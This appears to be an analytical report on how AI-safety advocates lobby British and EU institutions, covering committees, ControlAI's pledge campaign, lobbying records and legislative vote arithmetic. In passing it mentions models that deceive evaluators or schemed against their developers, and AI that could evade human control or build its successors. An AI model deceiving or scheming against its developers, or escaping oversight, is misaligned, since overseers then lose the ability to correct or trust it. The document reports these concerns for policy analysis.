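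Narayan's joint post reflects an awkward division of labour. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) puts that department in charge of AI strategy and AISI, while Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* lists AI regulation under the business department. A frontier AI bill could therefore need support from both. In the business department, Narayan ranks below the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds.

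Senior ministers also have special advisers. These are political appointees who, unlike civil servants, may take the party's side, and they lose their jobs when the minister does. They see much of what goes to the minister and can quickly tell an outsider whether an idea is politically possible.

Civil servants stay longer than ministers and draft the law. Frontier AI has no bill team yet, so an advocate has to work with the policy officials who set out the options for ministers. These officials need material they can defend to sceptical colleagues, such as a definition that a court could apply or an estimate of what testing would cost a developer.

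The prime minister can overrule all of them. Burnham's reorganisation gave him an AI Taskforce and a personal adviser on AI, both in a new office that serves him and the Cabinet.

AISI is the natural audience for technical researchers, such as someone with a better test for whether a model deceives its evaluators. But it does not write laws, so a campaigner with a draft bill would do better to take it to a minister. Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When AISI published a survey of frontier AI in December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the survey was not meant to make policy recommendations. Ministers had also narrowed AISI's remit earlier that year, when they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver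 Plan for Change* ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech.

### Whom to see in Brussels

One Commission department leads on each proposal. For AI, it is usually the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect), which drafted the AI Act and houses the AI Office. Lucilla Sioli, who ran AI policy there when the Commission proposed the Act, became the AI Office's first head in 2024. The AI Office consults outsiders about applying the Act, and its staff are well placed to notice where the law needs amending.

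DG Connect does not draft all of the Commission's AI legislation. The justice department drafted the AI Liability Directive, so an advocate who knew only DG Connect's officials would not have known the people writing it.

Before commissioners see a draft, the lead department sends it to the Commission's lawyers and to other interested departments, such as trade, justice or home affairs. Any department can object during this inter-service consultation. Advocates and companies that fail to persuade DG Connect can try another department.

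Commissioners' private offices, called cabinets, are small teams of political and policy advisers that settle questions the departments cannot. Senior members of the cabinets meet every week to prepare the commissioners' decisions, so advisers to the trade commissioner may have a say in a clause about AI. The most important cabinet for frontier AI belongs to Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish commissioner who took over the technology portfolio in December 2024.

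Advocates in Brussels can also reach officials through public consultations. The Commission normally asks the public for evidence before it drafts a major law, and runs a consultation that lasts about 12 weeks. Its 2020 white paper on AI drew more than 1,200 responses. British ministers can choose whether to consult.

### Who gets the meetings

British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used these lists to count AI-related ministerial meetings between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI. DSIT accounted for 314 of them, or roughly five a week. In DSIT's AI meetings, there were 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings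 there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

The comparison of 530 with one is not very fair, because it sets a whole industry against a single group with about three people working on British politicians, who mainly met backbenchers. The 8.7 to one ratio is more informative, though it does not quite fit the other figures, since 314 against 28 is about 11 to one. Meeting companies is also part of a technology minister's job. Some of the meetings were probably about investment or data centres, and a meeting does not prove that the minister agreed to anything.

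The lists also leave out a lot, including most contact with special advisers and junior officials. ControlAI told lgonza that it had briefed the prime minister's office, which a list of ministers' meetings can miss. Industry surely has more unrecorded contacts.

The post discloses its authors' conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some of ControlAI's staff founded or joined. ControlAI commented on the draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. But the meeting data come from official records that anyone can check, so the conflict matters more for how the authors classified the meetings and for the comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns, which takes up most of the post.

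The EU keeps better records. Lobbyists must join the Transparency Register, a public database of who they are and what they spend, before they can meet a commissioner, a cabinet member or the head of a department. The Commission publishes these meetings within two weeks. Since January 2025 it has also published lobbyists' meetings with its other managers, so the records now cover roughly 1,500 officials. An advocate can therefore look up which companies have met the official in charge of a file, and then ask for the minutes.

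Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used such records to count 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials during most of 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. In 2025 the same group and its German counterpart LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than one for every MEP. These totals cover lobbying on all digital laws, not just AI.

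Campaigners compiled both the London and Brussels ratios, using different years and different ways of sorting organisations, so the ratios cannot show which capital is more open. But they suggest that an official in either place will have heard the industry's case several times before an AI safety group arrives. A short rebuttal of a specific industry claim is then likely to be more useful than another introduction to the risks.

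### Select committees as a way in

A group that cannot get a meeting with a minister can still make the minister's officials deal with its argument by submitting it to a select committee. If the committee turns the argument into a recommendation, officials have to draft a reply, and the government has to take a position it may have preferred to avoid.

Committees can also question people who would never agree to debate a campaigner. On 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

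The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its call for an AI Safety and Security Bill only five weeks later. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, proper protection for whistleblowers and any legal power to obtain models for testing. The committee is now asking for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which gives outsiders another chance to contribute.

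The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, took much longer. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, came out on 14 September 2026 and deals mostly with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy.

Yet the committee also recommended a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ban would cover very powerful systems that may be able to evade effective human control, and a public consultation would settle the details. The committee also wanted an AI bill, an independent regulator that could keep dangerous systems off the market, and a law requiring developers of powerful models to submit them to AISI.

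The committee's membership helps explain the ban. lgonza names its chair, Alex Sobel, and another member, the Conservative Desmond Swayne, as ControlAI supporters. The committee ordered its report to be printed on 9 September, the day after Sobel introduced his own bill for a ban. Two of the 12 members cannot approve a report alone, so at least some of the others must have been persuaded or had no strong objection.

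In February 2026 the committee heard from the regulators for equality, data protection and communications. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the regulators wanted more money and a body to coordinate them, not a single AI regulator. The committee recommended a single regulator anyway. Advocates should therefore look at who sits on a committee before they spend weeks on a submission.

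The government missed its two-month deadline to reply. When the reply came, ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or legal powers for AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### What changed Burnham's mind

The chairs of the select committees together form the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister in person. Burnham made his first appearance on 30 November 2026, and used it to warn of AI that builds its own successors and to announce the cabinet committee on AI. He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

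- People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He had sounded much less worried in September. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked him about Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to AISI, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it "could be the source of solutions" (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). At least four explanations for the change are plausible.

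**AI incidents.** Days before the hearing, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, and that November had brought more reports of AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. The Cyprus Mail reports that the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre had both issued warnings that month. But the attack on the department cannot have started the shift, because ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes a speech in which Narayan was already promising to "legislate wherever necessary" by mid-October. A cyberattack is also mainly a reason to worry about criminals and hostile states, whereas Burnham's central warning was about humans losing control.

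AISI's letter explains Burnham's warning much better. He received it over the weekend before the hearing and read parts of it aloud. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Yet AISI had published alarming findings before. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was under five months. Burnham's predecessor gave no comparable speech in response. No 10 may also have asked for the letter because Burnham had already decided what to say.

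**Lab leaders.** Burnham talked to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he faced the committee. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises the principles for AI legislation that Amodei had published earlier in November, which include audits and independent evaluators. Burnham's third principle closely resembles them. But the lab leaders' warnings were public and equally available to Donald Trump, who declared that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reports.

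Parliamentary pressure may explain why Burnham is now pursuing the G20 agreement that ControlAI's letter asked for. In the 12 weeks before the hearing, he had faced Sobel's bill, the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians and two committee reports. The hearing also gave him a deadline for having something to announce. But Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had called for a treaty too, and it is an obvious idea for a G20 host. If MPs had forced Burnham to act, he would probably also have offered them a domestic bill.

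Burnham gave much of the credit to Narayan. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he admitted he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and said he was now extremely relieved that he had. Prime ministers often praise their colleagues, but they seldom volunteer that they doubted the need for the job. If he was being candid, having someone in the Cabinet to explain incidents and briefings may have mattered more than the incidents and briefings themselves.

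| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI incidents | Internal papers that propose the cabinet committee or the G20 plan soon after an attack, and cite it |
| AISI's briefing | Proof that AISI offered its letter unprompted, and that decisions followed its earlier advice |
| Lab leaders | Notes showing that Burnham had not settled on his four principles before the calls |
| Parliamentary pressure | Whips' reports, or briefing notes for the hearing, that treat MPs' demands as a threat |
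| Narayan's advocacy | Papers from his office that make the same case weeks earlier, against resistance from No 10 |

Some of this evidence should appear in 2027, when departments publish records of their ministers' meetings for late 2026. Advice to ministers is harder to get, because departments can refuse Freedom of Information requests for papers about how they made policy. Judging by the public evidence, the incidents probably made AI urgent, while AISI and Narayan persuaded Burnham that loss of control was part of the problem. Parliament chose the date. Campaigners may have helped beforehand, but the evidence for their influence is the weakest.

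### When a minister or a department disappears

Advocates lost a lot of access to ministers within days of Burnham's arrival in July 2026. He abolished DSIT, and its last secretary of state, Liz Kendall, left the government. He also sacked her predecessor, Peter Kyle, who had since become business secretary. Jones (2026) reports in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Reynolds took over the business department, with science added to his responsibilities. DSIT had existed for less than three and a half years, and even before it closed, an advocate who tried to befriend whoever ran it would have had to start again twice.

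The same changes helped anyone who knew Narayan. Junior ministers are much easier to meet than secretaries of state, and he had been one at DSIT before he began attending Cabinet. AISI's staff also moved closer to the prime minister.

Ministers can also become more useful to campaigners after they leave office. Serving ministers are expected to support government policy in public, so Jones could hardly have called for a treaty on superintelligence while he was in the Cabinet Office.

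Officials usually follow their work to its new department, so contacts among them survive better. But AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" (Raconteur, *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). Bills can also change departments midway. The culture department inherited DSIT's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and proposed 64 government amendments to it, according to Mondaq.

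The Commission changes less often and mostly on a known date. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the current term ends in late 2029. Ursula von der Leyen has been president since December 2019, and Britain has had five prime ministers in that time. A Brussels advocate can therefore plan several years ahead and expect many of the officials to stay at the Commission.

That stability has limits, and relationships with officials gave no protection when priorities changed at the top. Thierry Breton, who had steered the AI Act with fellow commissioner Margrethe Vestager, resigned suddenly in September 2024 after falling out with von der Leyen. Vestager left when the Commission's term ended that autumn. Little more than two months after taking office, the new Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive.

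### Quiet advice and public pressure

Advocates disagree about whether to advise officials privately or to campaign in public. Private advice lets an official adopt a good idea without appearing to give in. But the adviser has to be discreet and has no way to punish a government that ignores the advice.

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people it appointed in 2018, shows how private advice can fail at first and later partly succeed. Its members included many company representatives as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The group asked the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, industry members objected, and the term was removed from the ethics guidelines that the group published in April 2019. Metzinger then attacked the guidelines in the press as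 "ethics washing". In June 2019, however, the group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned social scoring by public authorities. It is hard to know how much Metzinger's public protest contributed to this change.

Public argument can also lead to a government post. In April 2023 Hogarth, then an investor in AI companies, wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to chair the taskforce that became AISI. His background probably helped, since ministers could not easily dismiss him as hostile to technology.

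ControlAI has not had the same success with ministers, and its bill for a ban was turned down within a day. Its defenders could argue that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. There is some evidence for the effect, but it offers ControlAI little support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found in online experiments that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as damaging property. A radical agenda alone did not have that effect, and ControlAI combines a radical demand with polite meetings. The participants were also members of the public, and a minister considering a bill may react differently.

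Whether advocates should focus on advising officials or building public pressure depends on whether officials are already drafting rules. In Brussels they usually are, because the AI Act needs guidance, reviews and amendments, so experts who can supply precise wording are usually in demand. In London there is no frontier AI bill to improve. Advisers can work quietly on the international standards that AISI has promised to publish, but ministers do not want a law, and quiet advice cannot make them want one. Public pressure is therefore more urgent there, provided that someone has a workable text ready if ministers change their minds.

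Few organisations can both work privately with officials and campaign publicly well, because officials share early ideas with people they trust not to publicise them, and a campaign depends on publicity. ControlAI has focused most of its small British team on backbenchers and peers, who are much easier to meet and have no drafts to keep confidential.

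## Recruiting individual legislators

Since late 2024 ControlAI's staff have run a pledge campaign, briefing backbenchers and peers one at a time and asking each to sign a short public statement. They hope that enough signatures will eventually persuade ministers to act.

### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza sets out the campaign's five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

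Recruiting a legislator starts with a cold email. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, describes how she recruits them. At first she looked for those with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to parliamentarians more widely. She follows up with those who do not answer, and asks everyone she meets which colleague to see next.

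Legislators accept partly because they have little other help. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez starts by handing over a 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She lets the parliamentarian read the signatories' names, which include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She does this instead of opening with the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, because a stranger who says that has to defend it immediately. Then she explains that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work,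 and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She also brings newspaper articles and polls, since politicians want to know whether voters care. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

ControlAI then asks the legislator to sign a text of three short paragraphs, which appears in its *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. They welcome specialised AI in fields such as medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised.

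The statement is shrewdly drafted. Signatories vouch only for what experts have said about extinction, and need not believe that it is likely. The statement also repeats a Labour manifesto promise, which makes it easier for Labour MPs to sign. But it does not mention a ban on superintelligence, so signatories did not agree to one by signing.

ControlAI then publishes the supporter's name and encourages them to speak or write about the subject. It also suggests things they can do in Parliament, which García Martínez began raising earlier in her briefings after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Supporters have since questioned ministers, and in January 2026 they took part in two Lords debates on superintelligence. In March, 11 MPs co-sponsored a "kill switch" amendment to a government bill, and in September Alex Sobel introduced the superintelligence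 bill.

Far fewer people reach the later steps. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, but lgonza counts only 20 public statements on extinction risk.

### Why the first names were the hardest

On 5 May 2026, 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had about three full-time advisers working on British politicians and had held more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza, 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already signed when they met ControlAI later did.

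Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings with people who had not signed, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. So roughly 45 people must have signed without a briefing or before theirs began. Some may have signed because a colleague had.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports that ControlAI started without any contacts in Parliament. Staffers and MPs who saw its draft statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first supporters had no respected colleague to point to if someone mocked them, and its advisers were still working out how to explain the problem. After about ten signatures, the total grew steadily with the number of briefings. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues, and García Martínez says that each new signature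 took less work.

The conversion rate supports part of this account. In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. For the overall rate to reach 48.5 per cent a year later, about three in five of those met after that must have signed. But by then her advisers also had a year's practice, and AI had become a bigger political subject. García Martínez herself mentions the scandal over sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was good enough.

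The growth may not have continued. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gave "over 125" in late August. Either ControlAI stopped updating the number or recruitment slowed sharply after May. ControlAI may have had other priorities, since it was preparing the bill and the letter to Andy Burnham. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the devolved signatories have probably left office.

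The September letter is better evidence that the campaign still had momentum. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, even though it asked for a ban, a much bigger commitment than the earlier, milder statement. Several, such as John McDonnell and Robin Butler, had already signed that statement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names the broadcaster Floella Benjamin as a signatory, and she was not on ControlAI's list in May, so the letter also brought in at least one new supporter.

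### Pressure from constituents

MPs pay attention to voters in their own constituencies and by convention don't deal with other MPs' constituents. Their offices normally answer a constituent's email, though a hundred identical emails may all get a standard reply.

ControlAI has an online tool that helps people write to their MP. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter are in the UK, and they have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these emails led directly to five to ten signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, whereas the briefings produced roughly one signature for every two meetings.

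The emails may have done more than that. García Martínez says they made the issue more prominent and helped her get meetings. They also cost ControlAI very little. But 10,000 emails is only about 15 per MP over more than a year, which a busy office could easily miss. When Friends of the Earth campaigned for a climate law in 2005, it got around 200,000 people to write, or about 300 for every MP.

A visit is harder for an MP to ignore. Most MPs hold regular surgeries, or advice sessions for constituents, and PauseAI UK also arranges group meetings between MPs and local people. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a participant's account of three Oxford constituents visiting their MP. They expected ten minutes and got 45, as much time as a professional adviser usually gets, but the MP did not promise to sign the letter they had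 brought up. This is only one anecdote.

Constituency pressure should work best on MPs with small majorities, and Labour has many of them. It has no effect on peers, who have no constituents and make up about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 names in 16 months is a good result, and concluded that its recruitment was among the fastest, at about 94 legislators a year, and among the most efficient, at about 31 per adviser.

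| Campaign | People recruited | Time | Staff working on legislators | What people agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | About 3 | Sign a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | 1–2 | Back the Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Support a referendum on EU membership |
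| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Join a group with broad green principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | Up to 2, informally | Sign letters against net-zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | Sign an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | Promise to vote with the climate in mind |
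| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Join cross-party groups on international development |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 | Sign a motion for a climate law |

Apart from lgonza's ties to ControlAI, the comparison is skewed in the group's favour because ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved politicians, while the totals for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask include only MPs. ControlAI's list in mid-May named 44 MPs, or about 33 a year. Zero Hour has 192 MPs, or about 35 a year, so the two campaigns have recruited MPs at nearly the same rate. The People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast.

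The Big Ask was faster still, recruiting roughly 275 MPs a year. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which the Commons almost never debates but MPs can add their names to. These motions lapse at the end of a session, so the signatures must have come within about 18 months, not the 3½ years in lgonza's table. The Big Ask had a much larger staff than ControlAI, but it still recruited more MPs per person.

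MPs risk little by signing an early day motion. Climate change was also a familiar subject by 2005, and Friends of the Earth had support from thousands of local activists and the singer Thom Yorke. ControlAI began without insiders, celebrities or public demand. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had previously signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. So ControlAI did well for a new group with a strange message, but there is little basis for calling its method more efficient than the others.

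Whether signatures lead to legislation matters more than how quickly a campaign collects them. The Big Ask got the law it wanted, as the government announced a climate bill in November 2006, 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. But the campaign had signatures from 64 per cent of MPs. David Cameron's Conservatives had also called for a climate bill, so Labour ministers risked looking less green than the opposition. No large party is competing with Labour over superintelligence in that way.

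Zero Hour is a more sobering case because its method most resembles ControlAI's. More than four times as many MPs support it, and they have backed a particular bill. When a Liberal Democrat took up that bill and got a Friday debate on it in January 2025, Labour MPs voted to adjourn the debate, and the bill went no further. Support from nearly 200 MPs had not given ministers a reason to let it pass.

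### MPs sign a lot of things

Most MPs sign motions, letters and pledges on dozens of subjects and then forget many of them. An early day motion in February 2026 about the dangers of AI chatbots drew 33 MPs' signatures, nearly as many as ControlAI's list had at the time. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a few dozen MPs dislike AI companies and will sign almost any criticism of them. Few of ControlAI's signatories seem to treat superintelligence as one of their main causes.

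ControlAI's supporters reply that people who knew Parliament had said legislators would not sign this statement. Legislators turned out to be willing to discuss human extinction in public, a subject other advocates had avoided for fear of seeming cranky. The supporters see a signature as a first step, after which the campaign can ask for something harder.

The signatures refute the prediction that nobody would sign, so advocates who are worried about extinction have less reason to talk about deepfakes instead. But a signature is weak evidence of how much work an MP will do or what the MP wants. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign, told him that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. A colleague who wants to halt frontier development could have signed the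 same statement.

Supporters' later actions are the best test of whether they meant what they signed. More than 70 signatures for an outright ban suggest that many of ControlAI's supporters did, though writing to the prime minister is still much easier than voting against him.

### What 44 MPs can do to a government

The 44 MPs on ControlAI's list make up 6.8 per cent of the Commons. Twenty-five of them are Labour, and the rest include all four Plaid Cymru MPs but only three Conservatives and one Liberal Democrat.

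If those 25 Labour MPs rebelled on a whipped vote and every MP outside Labour joined them, the government would still win by 378 votes to 261. Defeating it would take 84 Labour rebels. ControlAI would need another 59 Labour MPs, more than twice as many as it has now, and all 84 would have to be willing to defy the whip.

In July 2025 Labour suspended four MPs for repeated rebellions and removed three others from their posts as trade envoys. Five of those seven are on ControlAI's list of signatories: Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, Rosena Allin-Khan and Bell Ribeiro-Addy. The signatories are therefore braver as a group than they look, but whips already expect these five to cause trouble and would worry more about a signature from a backbencher who has never rebelled.

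The welfare revolt that helped get those MPs into trouble shows that signatures can matter when they threaten a specific vote. In June 2025 the government introduced a bill that would have made it harder to claim personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Meg Hillier, the Labour chair of the Treasury Committee, tabled an amendment that would have denied the bill a second reading. More than 120 Labour MPs signed it, and about 83 rebels would have been enough to defeat the government.

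Ministers could therefore count the votes they were about to lose, and they had only days to win them back. They first promised that existing claimants would keep their benefits. That satisfied Hillier but not everyone, so on 1 July, during the debate, they also dropped the new eligibility rules. The bill then passed its second reading by 75 votes, although 49 Labour MPs still opposed it.

| | ControlAI's statement | The welfare amendment |
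|---|---|---|
| Labour MPs who signed | 25 | More than 120 |
| What they signed | A general call for regulation | A refusal to let a particular bill proceed |
| Deadline | None | A vote on 1 July 2025 |
| Cost to ministers of ignoring it | Some criticism | Probable defeat |
| Result | Debates, questions and press coverage | The government dropped the main cuts |

Rebels were able to block the welfare bill partly because of their numbers and partly because ministers needed Parliament to pass it. Ministers are declining to bring a bill on frontier AI, so MPs have nothing to vote down. Even 84 committed Labour signatories could not make the government draft one, but they could threaten something else it wants or agree to vote for an AI amendment to one of its bills.

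For that purpose, the useful question to ask an MP is whether they would defy the whip to vote for a named amendment. Many more would say no to this than to being listed as a supporter. But a campaigner would learn more from a private list of 30 firm promises, or from knowing which MPs would agree if 50 colleagues went first, than from a public list of 100 supporters.

Signatures may matter more in the Lords, where the government has no majority. ControlAI's list in May named 44 peers, including a former defence secretary and a former minister for AI. That many votes could decide a close division.

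### What numbers can do in the European Parliament

A group of backbenchers the size of ControlAI's has no special rights at Westminster, whereas the European Parliament's rules give MEPs specific powers once enough of them sign.

| MEPs needed | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Propose amendments in committee; put a written question to the Commission |
| 36 (a twentieth), or any political group | Propose amendments in the plenary; demand a recorded vote |
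| 72 (a tenth), as individuals or through their groups | Force a plenary vote on a committee's decision to open negotiations |
| 361 (a majority of all MEPs) | Ask the Commission for a law; amend or reject the Council's position at second reading; block a delegated act |

If ControlAI recruited the same share of MEPs as it has of MPs, it would have 49. They could put an amendment on superintelligence to a vote of the full Parliament without needing a committee, a rapporteur or anyone's permission, whereas in the Commons the Speaker could leave such an amendment off the list for debate. The 49 MEPs could also demand a recorded vote, which would show campaigners how every MEP had voted. Passing the amendment would be much harder, because at first reading it would need a majority of the votes cast.

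To challenge a negotiating mandate, those 49 would have to find 23 more by the end of the day after the announcement in plenary. Campaigners who hope to use this power therefore need their 72 signatures more or less ready before the committee votes.

Challenges rarely succeed, and even a successful one can leave the challengers worse off. In October 2025 MEPs voted 318 to 309 to reject a committee's mandate on a law that would cut companies' sustainability duties. Many who voted against the mandate thought it weakened the rules too much. The bill then went to the plenary for amendment, and three weeks later the centre-right European People's Party and parties further to the right passed a version that cut the duties further. An advocate who wants stricter rules should therefore count the votes for the likely alternative before asking for a challenge.

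### Who can change an MEP's vote

Most MEPs decide how to vote with help from their political group, because nobody can master every amendment in a long voting session. Each group gives its members a list showing how to vote on each amendment, based largely on the advice of the colleague who has followed the bill, so persuading that colleague can bring in dozens of votes.

Any political group in the European Parliament can propose plenary amendments, even if it has fewer than 36 members, and 23 MEPs from seven countries are enough to form a group. Advocates who want an amendment proposed can therefore work with one willing group instead of running a pledge campaign. To force a vote on a mandate, though, the Greens or the Left would need support from MEPs outside their own group.

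Political groups in the European Parliament cannot discipline their members the way British whips can. They can deny a rebel the best reports and committee posts, but national parties choose who stands at the next election. Each party's MEPs form a national delegation within the group, and when a delegation disagrees with the group, its members usually follow their party at home. The German Christian Democrats, with about 30 MEPs, can therefore change the European People's Party's position or vote against it.

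How much an MEP fears the party or the voters depends on the electoral system. All EU countries elect their MEPs by some form of proportional representation, but they do it differently:

- In Germany, France and Spain, voters choose a party list and cannot change the order of the names. An MEP whose party puts them near the bottom will probably lose, however popular they are.
- In Italy, Finland and several other countries, voters can choose individual candidates, so it pays for an MEP to have a personal following.
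- Ireland's voters rank candidates in order of preference in three large constituencies, each with four or five seats. Irish MEPs compete with members of their own party as well as their opponents, and have good reason to answer local people.

A campaign that asks people to write to "their" representative is much easier to run in Ireland than in Spain, where 61 MEPs represent the whole country. A Spanish campaigner would probably do better to approach the party leadership in Madrid.

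### MEPs' letters on frontier AI

There seems to be no public pledge by MEPs on superintelligence comparable in scale to ControlAI's. ControlAI reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany, but does not mention the European Parliament. PauseAI briefed several MEPs in early 2026 and gave them a draft resolution, but this has had no visible result so far.

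MEPs have written joint letters about frontier AI, but the most successful had only 12 signatories. MEPs working on the AI Act published it in April 2023 in reply to the Future of Life Institute, which had called weeks earlier for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They did not endorse the pause, but they agreed that AI was advancing faster than expected. They asked Ursula von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to call a world summit on very powerful AI, and promised to put rules for such systems into the AI Act.

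Two months after the letter, Parliament adopted a position that included those rules. A summit also took place that November, though Britain organised it. Twelve signatures were far too few to table a plenary amendment, but they included those of both rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The signatories were mostly announcing what they were about to do, so the letter may have changed little.

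In March 2025, when they no longer controlled the text, some of the same negotiators wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to complain that the draft code of practice would make it voluntary for developers to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final code asked developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but left discrimination off the list of risks they must always assess.

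## Changing a government bill at Westminster

A legislator who has signed a pledge on AI can act on that pledge by proposing an amendment to a bill that ministers already want to pass. Alex Sobel tried this in 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and his amendment was included in a full Commons debate. The bill he introduced a few months later to ban superintelligence has had only one ten-minute speech.

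Ministers can let a private member's bill run out of time on a Friday, but they have to find time for their own bills and respond to other people's amendments. A proposal that fails at one stage can also be made again at the next. Ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025). AI amendments have since come up at four stages, and the last of them was the government's own. The drawback is that an amendment has to fit a bill that someone else designed for another purpose.

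### What fits in a cyber security bill

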